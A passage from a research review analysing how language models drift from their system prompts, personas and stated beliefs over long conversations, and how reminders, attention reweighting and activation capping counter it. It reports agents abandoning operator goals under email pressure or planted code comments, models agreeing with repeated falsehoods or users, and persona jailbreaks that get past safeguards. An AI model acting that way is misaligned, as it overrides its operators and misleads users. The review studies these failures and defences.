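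The claim that every model has its own separate region is less secure than it appears. To test it, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies, and treated a score above 1 as separation. But that average distance always equals the two models' spreads added together plus the squared distance between their centres. If W_A and W_B are the spreads and d is the distance between centres, the score is

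$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B + d^2}{W_A}.$$

It exceeds 1 even when two models share the same centre, if the neighbour's replies vary at all. The repeated runs are better evidence of separate regions.

It is also unclear whether the debates had settled. Ko and Geiping define an endpoint as the reply in the last turn, so every debate has an endpoint, even if the style is still changing. For five of the eight models compared, the final replies varied more between topics than the first replies had. Ko and Geiping describe the end states as broad regions rather than single points.

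When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated its own copy. The effect varied greatly between the 17 pairings. The gap shrank by 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but grew slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way towards its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. Models also picked up traits from their partners, commenting more on the conversation when paired with Haiku and flattering more when paired with GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5.

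A single mixing weight doesn't fully describe this movement, because the models' final replies also lay off the line between the two regions, typically by about 0.8 of the distance between them. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between single replies, but some may be new behaviour that neither model shows when talking to a copy of itself.

### A test that could decide

The trajectories so far favour the view that drift has a limit over the view that evidence in the context keeps adding up at full weight. If it did, models should keep drifting through a long coding session unless the change were already complete, and *ContextEcho* found no such growth. The results cannot distinguish a ceiling from slow power-law growth, because the conversations were too short, the context was mostly a fixed window, or the measure would also be flat after a complete change. The spiritual bliss state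 suggests that feedback can make a model drift a long way before it settles.

A better test would run for at least 200 turns, keep the whole conversation in the context, and use user messages that all favour the same character by about the same amount. The push would need to be weak enough to keep that character's probability between about 10% and 90%, where growth in the log odds would still be visible. Between turns 50 and 200, the total evidence doubles under the power law with α = 0.5 but grows by less than 1% under discounting with ρ = 0.9.

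Half the runs should use scripted replies and the other half the model's own. If only the runs with the model's own replies kept drifting, feedback would be the likely cause. Each condition would also need many runs, because an average could hide a split between runs that stayed at the default and runs that drifted from it.

The researchers should then stop pushing and continue with neutral messages and scripted neutral replies. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the evidence has reached its ceiling of 5 doublings. After ten neutral turns, only about half a doubling of evidence is left. If the prior has kept its full weight, the default is ahead again by 68 to 1. If the prior has faded too, the other character is still slightly ahead, at about 1.5 to 1. If older evidence never fades, the odds are the same as when the pushing stopped.

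## Changes in stated values, beliefs and actions

Most of the measurements so far are of a model's manner, self-description or internal activity, and do not show whether a conversation also changes what the model endorses and does.

### Beliefs before and after a task

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task that filled their context. They measured stated belief by having the model choose between two opposing statements. To measure behaviour, they gave the model a job that used invented software tools, where each choice implied a position, and another model judged which side the choice favoured.

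Two of the tasks involved a second model that argued back. In the debate task, each model defended its own view. In the persuasion task, the second model used one technique for ten rounds, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, chosen because models disagreed about them.

The other two tasks had no persuader. The model either read and summarised political texts of up to 80,000 words, such as *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*, or researched such a text on the web. The questions asked before and after each task covered 51 political issues, including gun control and abortion.

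The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column covers factual arguments.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
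| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | | | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

The high figures for debate and persuasion come from questions on which models already disagreed, so they probably overstate how easily a model would give up a settled view. Some of the changes may have been improvements. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the safety requests and tended to convince its partner that the requests might be harmful, so part of GPT-5's large shift may have been towards caution.

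### Reading with no persuader

The reading results matter most for the mixing explanation because nobody was trying to change the model's mind. They are also weaker than the table suggests, since it counts changes in both directions. After conservative texts, GPT-5's answers became more conservative by a net 7.2 percentage points, and after progressive texts they became more progressive by 1.4. If both kinds of text count equally, the average net movement towards the text was 4.3 points. With t for the share of answers that moved towards the text and a for the share that moved away,

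$$t+a=13.5,\qquad t-a=4.3,$$

so t is 8.9 and a is 4.6. About a third of GPT-5's changes went against what it had just read. Some of these are probably ordinary variation between samples, which an experimenter could measure by asking the question twice with nothing in between.

Geng and colleagues say that all the models moved towards the views in the texts they read, but their figures show Gemini 2.5 Pro moving 5.1 points in the progressive direction after reading conservative texts. The models started out mostly progressive, which left more room to move in the conservative direction. The shift after conservative texts generally grew as the models read more, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while the shift after progressive texts appeared early or not at all.

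To find out whether particular arguments caused the shifts, the researchers masked the sentences most relevant to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers, and masking the 200 most relevant sentences made no difference. For DeepSeek V3.1, the rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7%. The test used three texts on each side and ten questions, so each rate is based on 30 answers and DeepSeek's drop amounts to three.

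The paper concludes that the general framing of the text matters more than specific information. That would fit the idea that the model infers a kind of speaker, but the evidence is weak. When Grok received only the 200 most relevant conservative sentences, it again changed 90% of its answers, so for that model either part of the text was enough to change them.

### Did words and actions move together?

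Changes in a model's stated answers are only loosely related to changes in its actions. Claude Sonnet 4 changed more of its actions than its stated answers after a debate, while GPT-5 did the opposite. The choice of persuasion technique affected both models' stated answers but had no detectable effect on their actions. Stated answers shifted within the first few rounds of persuasion, whereas changes in actions kept growing up to the tenth round.

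The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the table gives overall rates, so a model that changed 40% of its answers and 40% of its actions might have changed them on different questions. Second, each model's action figures are similar after reading and after research, although the figures for stated answers often differ a great deal, and a noisy test of behaviour would produce the same pattern. The growth over ten rounds of persuasion is better evidence that actions really changed.

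### Agents that lose sight of a goal

Investment decisions provide a more direct measure of behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of an invented fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never ordered a change. The main drift score is

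$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e,$$

where φ_b is the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, and φ_e is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Movement in the other direction counts as zero.

When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. The profit-seeking agents may have drifted more because of a trained preference for the environment or because the environmental emails were more persuasive. Telling the agent to ignore everything except its goal nearly eliminated the drift.

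In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. This phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's buying decisions never drifted in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of only 16 quarters. Agents were worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones. When the researchers asked each agent to state its goal at the end, the models that had drifted most in their investments also named the wrong goal most often, so words and actions agreed, at least in this test.

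To find the cause, Arike and colleagues first replaced the temporary phase with one message of equal length, made of a single repeated token. This produced much less drift in nearly every case. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these replies the context contained, the more the agents failed at their task, and the models that had drifted most before also tended to do worst in this test. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

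### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-4o mini showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 steps. But when models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. In some of these runs, the other models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares they had inherited.

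In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. The new instruction conflicted with the model's earlier actions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet usually did too when it could reason before answering.

A single weight on the system prompt cannot describe these results. The Gemini models followed a rewritten system prompt over their own past actions, but followed the user when a user message gave a goal that contradicted the system prompt. Qwen usually followed the system prompt over the user, but ignored a rewritten system prompt that conflicted with its past actions. The weight seems to depend on what the system prompt conflicts with.

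Recovery from inherited drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models given a transcript of drifting behavior in this setting recovered quickly. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

### When trained values override an instruction

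A coding agent may drift towards the values it acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), agents completed 12 programming tasks in random order under a rule in the system prompt. One such rule told them to save time by reusing an earlier login check, while comments in the code argued for the opposite value, security.

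GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. GPT-5 mini drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. When the rule put usefulness ahead of privacy, comments favouring privacy took it from never breaking the rule to breaking it almost every time. Grok Code Fast 1 instead abandoned privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

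In the mixing formula, the comments and GPT-5 mini's trained values both favoured security, and together they outweighed the system prompt. Even if this change towards security was harmless, anyone who can edit the code could use the same method to make an agent ignore its operator.

### Values measured turn by turn

Several studies have asked models about their values repeatedly during a conversation. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed models at the first turn to express strong or weak benevolence, then asked 100 questionnaire items in succession, repeating the process 50 times with the items in different orders. As happens with instructed personas, the effect of the instruction faded, with answers drifting back towards neutral from both extremes, slightly faster from the negative one.

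*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) estimated values from the models' internal activity instead of their answers. The ten-turn conversations involved trade-offs between concern for everyone's welfare and personal power, and between independence and security. Without instructions, the three models leaned towards general welfare and independence. When only the simulated user pushed for a value, the model's score moved towards that value.

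The researchers also steered the model, by prompt or by changing its activity, while the user pushed in the opposite direction. In 39 of 48 comparisons, the average score ended up on the side the model had favoured from the start, whether the user or the steering pushed towards that side. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's existing bias determines the outcome. A simpler reading is that the two pushes roughly cancelled. If b is the original lean and the pushes are u and −u, the score is still b, even if the model puts up no extra resistance. On either reading, the prior keeps its influence for at least ten turns.

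The first answer can be a misleading baseline. When Qwen3-14B was prompted towards independence and the user favoured security, the score was 2.10 in the first reply and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second onwards. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked internal measures of states such as wellbeing in eight models and found a similar early drop. Wellbeing fell by 0.63 standard deviations over ten turns, but by only 0.17 after the second turn. A study with one early and one late measurement could not distinguish a gradual change from an immediate adjustment to being in a conversation.

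Other studies found little change. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play people with value profiles from the World Values Survey. With GPT-4o, 1.9% of these personas drifted under a strict criterion and 0.8% under a lenient one. However, the measure understates late changes because it compares the first two conversations with the complete history, which includes those two. Many personas with moderate values also came across as more extreme than their profiles, which the drift rate doesn't measure. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) found that chatbots' use of moral language stayed roughly level during conversations with people. The chatbots could still have changed which values they defended.

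Repeated measurements also vary without any conversation. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had three models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. In the first round, GPT-4.1 found the person asking blameless in 78.8% of cases in one debate and 84.9% in another. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the same question in five new conversations and counts a change as drift only to the extent that it exceeds the variation among those answers.

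### The same falsehood, fifty times

Repeating a claim adds pressure to agree with it but no evidence. In a *Scientific Reports* study, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested seven models on 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", repeating each one 50 times in a single conversation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that the models affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies.

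Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest figure, at four replies out of 5,000. GPT-3.5 had the highest. It affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 3.1%, and the other four models stayed below 1.5%. All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026. The figures may slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers also counted replies that rejected the statement but introduced another serious falsehood.

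GPT-3.5 usually rejected a false statement throughout the conversation. Sometimes it alternated between rejecting and accepting it, either from early on or after first rejecting it for a while. A model that steadily accumulated evidence for the falsehood should not keep switching answers. Random sampling could produce this pattern if the two answers had become about equally probable.

Kelley reports in *Study*, an announcement from the university, that all seven models did worse on obscure topics. False statements about these topics made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations, so the models were about 1.4 times as likely to affirm them as false statements about better-known topics. The mixing explanation predicts this, because the prior should be weaker for facts that appear rarely in training text. But the user was always the one repeating the falsehood, so a model that had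 learned to please users would also agree.

### Agreement with the user

Learned agreeableness, or sycophancy, is the main rival explanation. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that affirm their views, so training on those ratings rewards agreement. A sycophantic model should move towards the user's view in particular, whereas under the mixing explanation it should move towards whatever text accumulates, whoever wrote it.

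Geng and colleagues' reading experiment favours mixing over agreeableness as an explanation, since the user expressed no political opinion. It isn't decisive, because a model might infer that someone who asks for a summary capturing the spirit of *The Conservative Mind* likes the book. The random strings in the trading simulation are harder to explain by agreeableness, as no user would approve of an agent that answers in gibberish. Inherited drift is also hard to explain this way, because the newer models continued another agent's mistakes.

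Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They added a false claim to multiple-choice questions and varied only its source. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user. When the user and such a source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. But an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. So models seem to give the user's text some extra weight, as agreeableness predicts, on top of a general tendency to use whatever is in the context.

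In another test, the model was told either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. Which it was told made little difference. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was not trying to win the user's approval, but a habit acquired in training could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

They also tested whether deference to users and responsiveness to credible sources share a mechanism in two smaller models. Setting 1,000 weights to zero, selected only for their role in deference, made the models less responsive to credible sources too, while general abilities stayed close to normal. A second set of weights, selected using only credible sources, overlapped with the first by about a third. Repeating the selection for deference with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the mechanisms appear to be only partly shared.

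These findings all concern factual questions. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism underlies excessive praise or validation, which is closer to what happened in the Brooks transcripts. Agreeableness could therefore explain a larger share of those cases than of the factual ones.

Real conversations show the influence of both context and prior. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people, an average of 90 queries each, and placed it before requests for personal advice. A memory profile of the user raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4. Synthetic conversations unrelated to the user also raised agreement, by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini. Information about the person seems to matter more here than the amount of text.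 GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either real conversations or profiles.

Jain and colleagues also asked participants whether the model's political explanations reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards participants' views only when the model could infer those views accurately. We would expect this from an agreeable model, but the user's political remarks are also part of the accumulated text, which could also explain the shift.

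### Register, belief and evidence

A model may change its answers on a questionnaire without changing its values. For example, a model that has just summarised a conservative book may answer the next question in the book's voice. In ANCHOR, questionnaire results and judgements of behaviour disagreed for companion personas, and the same could happen with political opinions. Asking the question in several registers, and then giving the model a practical choice in an unrelated task, would help distinguish a change in style from a change in preference.

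A genuine change of belief may be correct. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark for treating every changed answer as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates messages that only express disagreement, such as "are you sure?", from messages that contain new evidence. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule would justify.

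Suppose a model is 90% sure of one of two answers, and a source that is right 80% of the time endorses the other. The odds should fall from 9 to 1 to

$$9 \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.25,$$

which leaves the model 69% sure of its original answer. A fall to 50% would be too large, and no change at all would be too small. If the source merely repeats itself, the model should stay at 69%. Counting the repetition as independent evidence would reduce the odds to 0.56 and make the wrong answer the more probable one.

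A test that penalises every change would reward a model for ignoring the source. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, half of the user's suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of all suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, so such a test would rate Opus as far more stable. But when the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted only 27% of them, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

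## Ways to restore the weight of a stable persona

To make a persona steadier, a developer can add text that favours it, remove old text that competes with it, make the network give the system prompt more weight, or strengthen the default that training built into the parameters. The first two methods require control only over what the model reads. Most of the others require access to the network itself, which users of closed models don't have.

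### Repeating the instructions

The simplest method is to show the model its system prompt again. Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the agent told to reply in French, inserted the whole system prompt before each user message with a fixed probability. Users don't see the copies, but a 500-token prompt repeated before each of 50 messages takes up 25,000 tokens of the context window.

A shorter reminder uses fewer tokens. Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the simulated shop and airline conversations. Average divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 6% to 12% in three models, and a judge model's ratings of their replies rose by 16% to 27%. The averages include turns before the first reminder, so they probably understate the immediate effect on divergence. The ratings may overstate the reminder's effect, because the judge was also given the goal, and a reply that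 echoes a just-restated goal will seem well aligned.

In the rewriting task, the paper's estimates of the equilibrium fell with reminders for Llama 8B, from 20.4 to 17.6, but rose for Llama 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper reports that reminders consistently lowered it. Each estimate was fitted to only seven changes, so both differences are weak evidence about the effect of reminders.

### One anchor and several placebos

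*ContextEcho* tested an anchor, a single insertion of about 78 tokens between a coding session and the probe. One user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. Another asks for one-line commands without explanation and gives an example. A scripted reply follows each message.

The researchers also tried placebos, which had the same form but unrelated content, such as unit conversions. The table shows Claude Sonnet 5's mean scores over ten sessions. A score of 3 is fully assistant-like.

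| Inserted text | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo, short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo, unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo, numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions without the example, before the session and again before the probe | 2.99 |

The anchor raised the score by 1.37 points, and the placebos raised it by 0.36 to 0.62. So a quarter to almost half of the benefit came from any brief, orderly exchange just before the question. Stating the instructions twice worked as well as the anchor.

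In some models, the anchor did more than restore the original persona, which is the effect *ContextEcho* attributes to it. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after meaningless filler and 2.77 with the anchor, although the coding session had hardly changed its score. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler and 3.00 with the anchor. The anchor is an instruction stating that the model has no preferences, and the probes are questions about its preferences, so a high score may show little more than that the model followed a recent instruction.

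Testing the parts of the anchor separately supports this interpretation. The identity reminder alone corrected the answers to the probes, but models still followed the one-line format only about 30% of the time. The example command alone had the opposite effect. If the reminder had changed what the model inferred about who was speaking, the model's formatting should have improved too.

On four strict-format tasks that the anchor did not mention, such as writing a table with an exact header, Sonnet 5 passed 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo. The anchor therefore had no measurable benefit over the placebo. The anchor's advantage over no insertion shrank from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the insertion to 3.3 points 100 messages later.

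The effect on self-description lasted much longer. Sonnet 5 stayed close to the top score even when about 100 messages from the real session separated the anchor from the probe. In contrast, the effect of restating the session's original goal faded, and the score moved back towards its level with no insertion. In all four Anthropic models tested, the identity text worked slightly better in a recent user message than in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points. This fits the idea that recent text has more influence, although the anchor's long-lasting effect fits it less well.

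### When to remind, and of what

A program could monitor the conversation and send a reminder only when the persona has drifted. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared this with sending reminders on a fixed schedule in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms in the latest messages, for a total of 0 to 54.

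On the fixed schedule, the model received reminders after the second, fourth and sixth of seven measurements. The adaptive program sent one when the score had moved about 4.3 points from the first measurement. Reminders contained either the full persona or two sentences telling the model to remember it. In another condition, a second model wrote a two-to-four-sentence instruction about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong.

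| Intervention | First score | Last score | Fall | Reduction in later rate of decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 19.9 | |
| Fixed schedule, short reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 22% |
| Fixed schedule, full persona | 26.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 35% |
| After drift, short reminder | 26.6 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 27% |
| After drift, full persona | 26.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 38% |
| After drift, tailored instruction | 26.6 | 18.9 | 7.7 | 87% |

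Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no overall advantage over sending reminders on a schedule. With the fixed texts, the adaptive program typically sent four or five reminders, compared with three on the schedule. The adaptive program also acts only after the persona has drifted. Different thresholds might work better, but the paper didn't test them.

The tailored instruction did much better than the fixed texts, but the 87% figure covers only the period after the second measurement, when interventions could begin to take effect. Scores had already fallen steeply by then. Over the whole conversation, the tailored instruction reduced the fall by 61%. The model that wrote the instruction also received ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so the instruction may have improved the score partly by targeting those symptoms.

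The reminders had short-lived effects, which is unsurprising because the software removed each one after a single reply. With the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points from one measurement to the next when no reminder came between them and hardly changed when one did. The replies written under a reminder stayed in the context but evidently were not enough to maintain the persona. In *ContextEcho*, by contrast, the anchor itself stayed in the context.

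A steady score does not guarantee an accurate portrayal, because the tailored instructions were designed to reproduce the student's behaviour in the first four turns, even if that behaviour was a caricature. Some of the decline may also have been natural, since a student who has already described a distracted morning has fewer symptoms left to mention.

### Removing old text

Starting a new conversation removes all the competing text, but the user loses everything they have explained unless they or the software carry it over. Many agent programs therefore use compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary.

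In the 169 cases of compaction in *ContextEcho*, the drift gap fell by an average of 0.03 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.08 as negligible, but the average gap in these sessions was only 0.165, so a change of 0.08 would be almost half of it. The result rules out a complete reset on average, but a moderate reduction is still possible.

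The summaries may have carried the drift over, or new coding text may soon have restored it. Comparing a plain factual summary with one that imitates the session's style would help show which happened.

Software can instead remove only some of the old text. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) studied this method, called clipping, in agents that tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier replies. Clipping reduced the attention from new replies to the corresponding parts of earlier ones by 7%. As in the coin-flip experiments, we can't tell from a change in attention how much behaviour will change.

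Another approach stores standing instructions separately so that they survive when the history is cut. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, put them in a dedicated prefix and managed the rest of the dialogue under different rules. On a benchmark of long conversations, a judge's score rose from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10, and replies came 2.91 times faster on average. Scores also improved on role-playing tasks in Chinese and English. The experiments used models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Because the system handles both the instructions and the history differently, it is unclear from these overall scores which change helped.

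### Increasing attention to the system prompt

Split-softmax, developed by Li and colleagues, leaves the text alone and changes the attention weights. Let π be the system prompt's share of attention at one attention head and α_i the weight on token i. The method replaces the weights with

$$\alpha'_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{for tokens in the system prompt,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{for all other tokens.} \end{cases}$$

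The intervention raises the system prompt's share of the weights from π to π^k, and the weights still sum to one. The exponent k lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller k makes the intervention stronger. If π is 0.04 and k is 0.5, the new share is 0.2, so each weight on the system prompt becomes five times as large and every other weight shrinks by a sixth.

Split-softmax slows the decline in attention without stopping it. If the original share later falls to 0.01, the adjusted share falls from 0.2 to 0.1. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* says the method guarantees the system prompt a minimum share, but the formula sets no minimum, since π^k approaches zero as π does.

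Classifier-free guidance works on the model's predictions instead. The software runs the model twice for each token, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log \hat p(w) = \log p_{\text{without}}(w) + \omega\,\bigl[\log p_{\text{with}}(w) - \log p_{\text{without}}(w)\bigr].$$

It then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. When ω is 1, the result is the ordinary prediction with the system prompt, and larger values strengthen the prompt's effect. The main drawback is the computation needed for the second run.

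The formula suggests why guidance might weaken in a long conversation. If we treat a whole reply as one choice, a cheerful reply might have a probability of 60% with the system prompt and 20% without it. Guidance with ω at 1.5 would raise the 60% to 79%. If the system prompt later lost most of its effect, so that the probabilities were 24% and 20%, the same guidance would raise the 24% only to 26%, because it amplifies the difference between the two probabilities, which would then be small.

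### The comparison at equal cost

Any of these methods can make a model follow its system prompt more closely if applied strongly enough, so a fair comparison has to include the damage to other abilities. Li and colleagues measured this damage in LLaMA2-chat-70B by asking questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, partway through the conversations. They varied the strength of guidance, prompt repetition and split-softmax, and compared settings that lowered the MMLU score by about the same amount.

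Guidance worked very well in the first round, but the benefit did not carry over into later rounds. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later. Across the tested strengths, split-softmax gave equal or better stability for a given drop in MMLU performance, and it used no extra context. The comparison used only five system prompts in 20 ordered pairs, so the ranking could change with other instructions.

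It makes sense that repeating the system prompt works better than split-softmax late in a conversation, because each new copy is recent text, while split-softmax has to keep boosting the original prompt's shrinking share of attention.

### Later methods for strengthening instructions

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a simpler adjustment called InstaBoost. It adds a constant B to the score of every instruction token before the network converts the scores into attention weights, which multiplies the odds of attending to the instructions, π/(1 − π), by e^B. To raise a share of 0.04 to 0.2, B must be ln 6, or about 1.8. If the original share falls to 0.01, the same B gives 0.057, compared with 0.1 for split-softmax.

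Across 15 tasks, InstaBoost matched or outperformed prompting, steering of internal activity and earlier attention methods. The paper models instruction following as a competition between rules in the instructions and rules suggested by the rest of the context. It proves that, in this model, more attention to the instructions makes them harder to override. According to the paper, too much attention to them can suppress context needed for the task.

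*SinkTrack* (2026) uses the first token to anchor the model to the initial context. In transformers, this token carries almost no meaning but keeps an exceptionally high share of attention while attention to the rest of the early text falls, an effect known as the attention sink.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* also describes instruction-guided attention, a 2026 method by Robinette and colleagues that separates the attention pathways for instructions and other context. According to the paper, their study found compliance improvements of up to 79%. The study also tested repeated instructions and summaries, so that figure may not be for the attention method.

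### A floor under the default persona

Activation capping is meant to protect the default persona when there is no instructed role to repeat. *The Assistant Axis* sets a minimum for how assistant-like the network's internal activity can be. At each token and each chosen layer, the software compares the activity h with the axis v and applies

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0).$$

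Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the minimum. If v has length one and τ is 10, activity at position 13 doesn't change, because the smaller of 13 − 10 and 0 is 0. At position 4, the smaller of 4 − 10 and 0 is −6, so the software adds 6v, which raises the position to 10. The components of the activity at right angles to the axis don't change, and they include much of the information about the subject of the conversation.

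To choose τ, the researchers collected the positions of 912,000 replies in which the models acted as themselves or played other roles. They tried setting τ at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these positions, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. According to the paper, the average default reply also lies near the 25th percentile. If so, capping must slightly alter many ordinary replies as well as those that have drifted.

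Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers tried blocks of adjacent layers of different widths and depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

With these settings, harmful replies fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards. The researchers found no overall loss on four tests of ability:

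- following precise instructions (541 problems)
- general knowledge (1,400)
- school mathematics (1,000)
- emotional intelligence (171)

Some settings even improved a few scores slightly.

Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave a rate of 26% to 35%. That is well above the 0.5% to 4.5% rate when the researchers asked the same kinds of harmful question without a persona. They also chose the settings by their results on these tests, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new prompts.

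Most of this evidence concerns a single hostile prompt rather than a long conversation. The paper's evidence on drift itself comes from replayed conversations with Qwen and Llama. For example, capped Llama recognised signs of serious distress that it had missed without capping. In a live conversation, the user would have responded to the better replies, so the later messages might have been quite different.

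### Capping and constant steering

Constant steering adds the same amount of v at every token, so it pushes even a reply that is already assistant-like further towards the assistant end, while capping acts only when the activity falls below the minimum. In *The Assistant Axis*, this steering also reduced harmful replies, but it slightly increased refusals in some models.

The two methods also differ in the formula for personas. Constant steering acts like a stronger prior, which delays the crossover but doesn't prevent it. If position on the axis corresponded exactly to the log odds, a floor set at odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the default persona would prevent the crossover. The match is bound to be looser than that, and a model can be harmful in ways the axis does not measure.

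Constant steering did not restore Qwen's assistant-like self-description in *ContextEcho*. This does not contradict the capping results, because the experiment steered only at layer 32 and did not score harm. Capping Qwen at layers 46 to 53 and then running the *ContextEcho* probes would give a direct comparison.

*DIAL* (2026) tested how long a constant push to bring a chosen concept into a model's replies lasts. Its method adjusts the model's activations at every token, so the push stays recent as the conversation grows. The effect carried over to later turns better than that of a version that relied on a line of text, even though neither was trained on multi-turn conversations.

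### Training for consistency

Training could give a stable persona more weight without special software during the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes a 2025 experiment in which Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning over several turns to reward a model for replies consistent with its persona. Inconsistency fell by more than 55%. Ellmo's company summary reports gains of a similar size but may describe the same work, so the two should not count as independent results.

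Rewarding a model for matching its persona description encourages it to recover after a lapse, but rewarding it for agreeing with its own earlier replies could make the lapse permanent.

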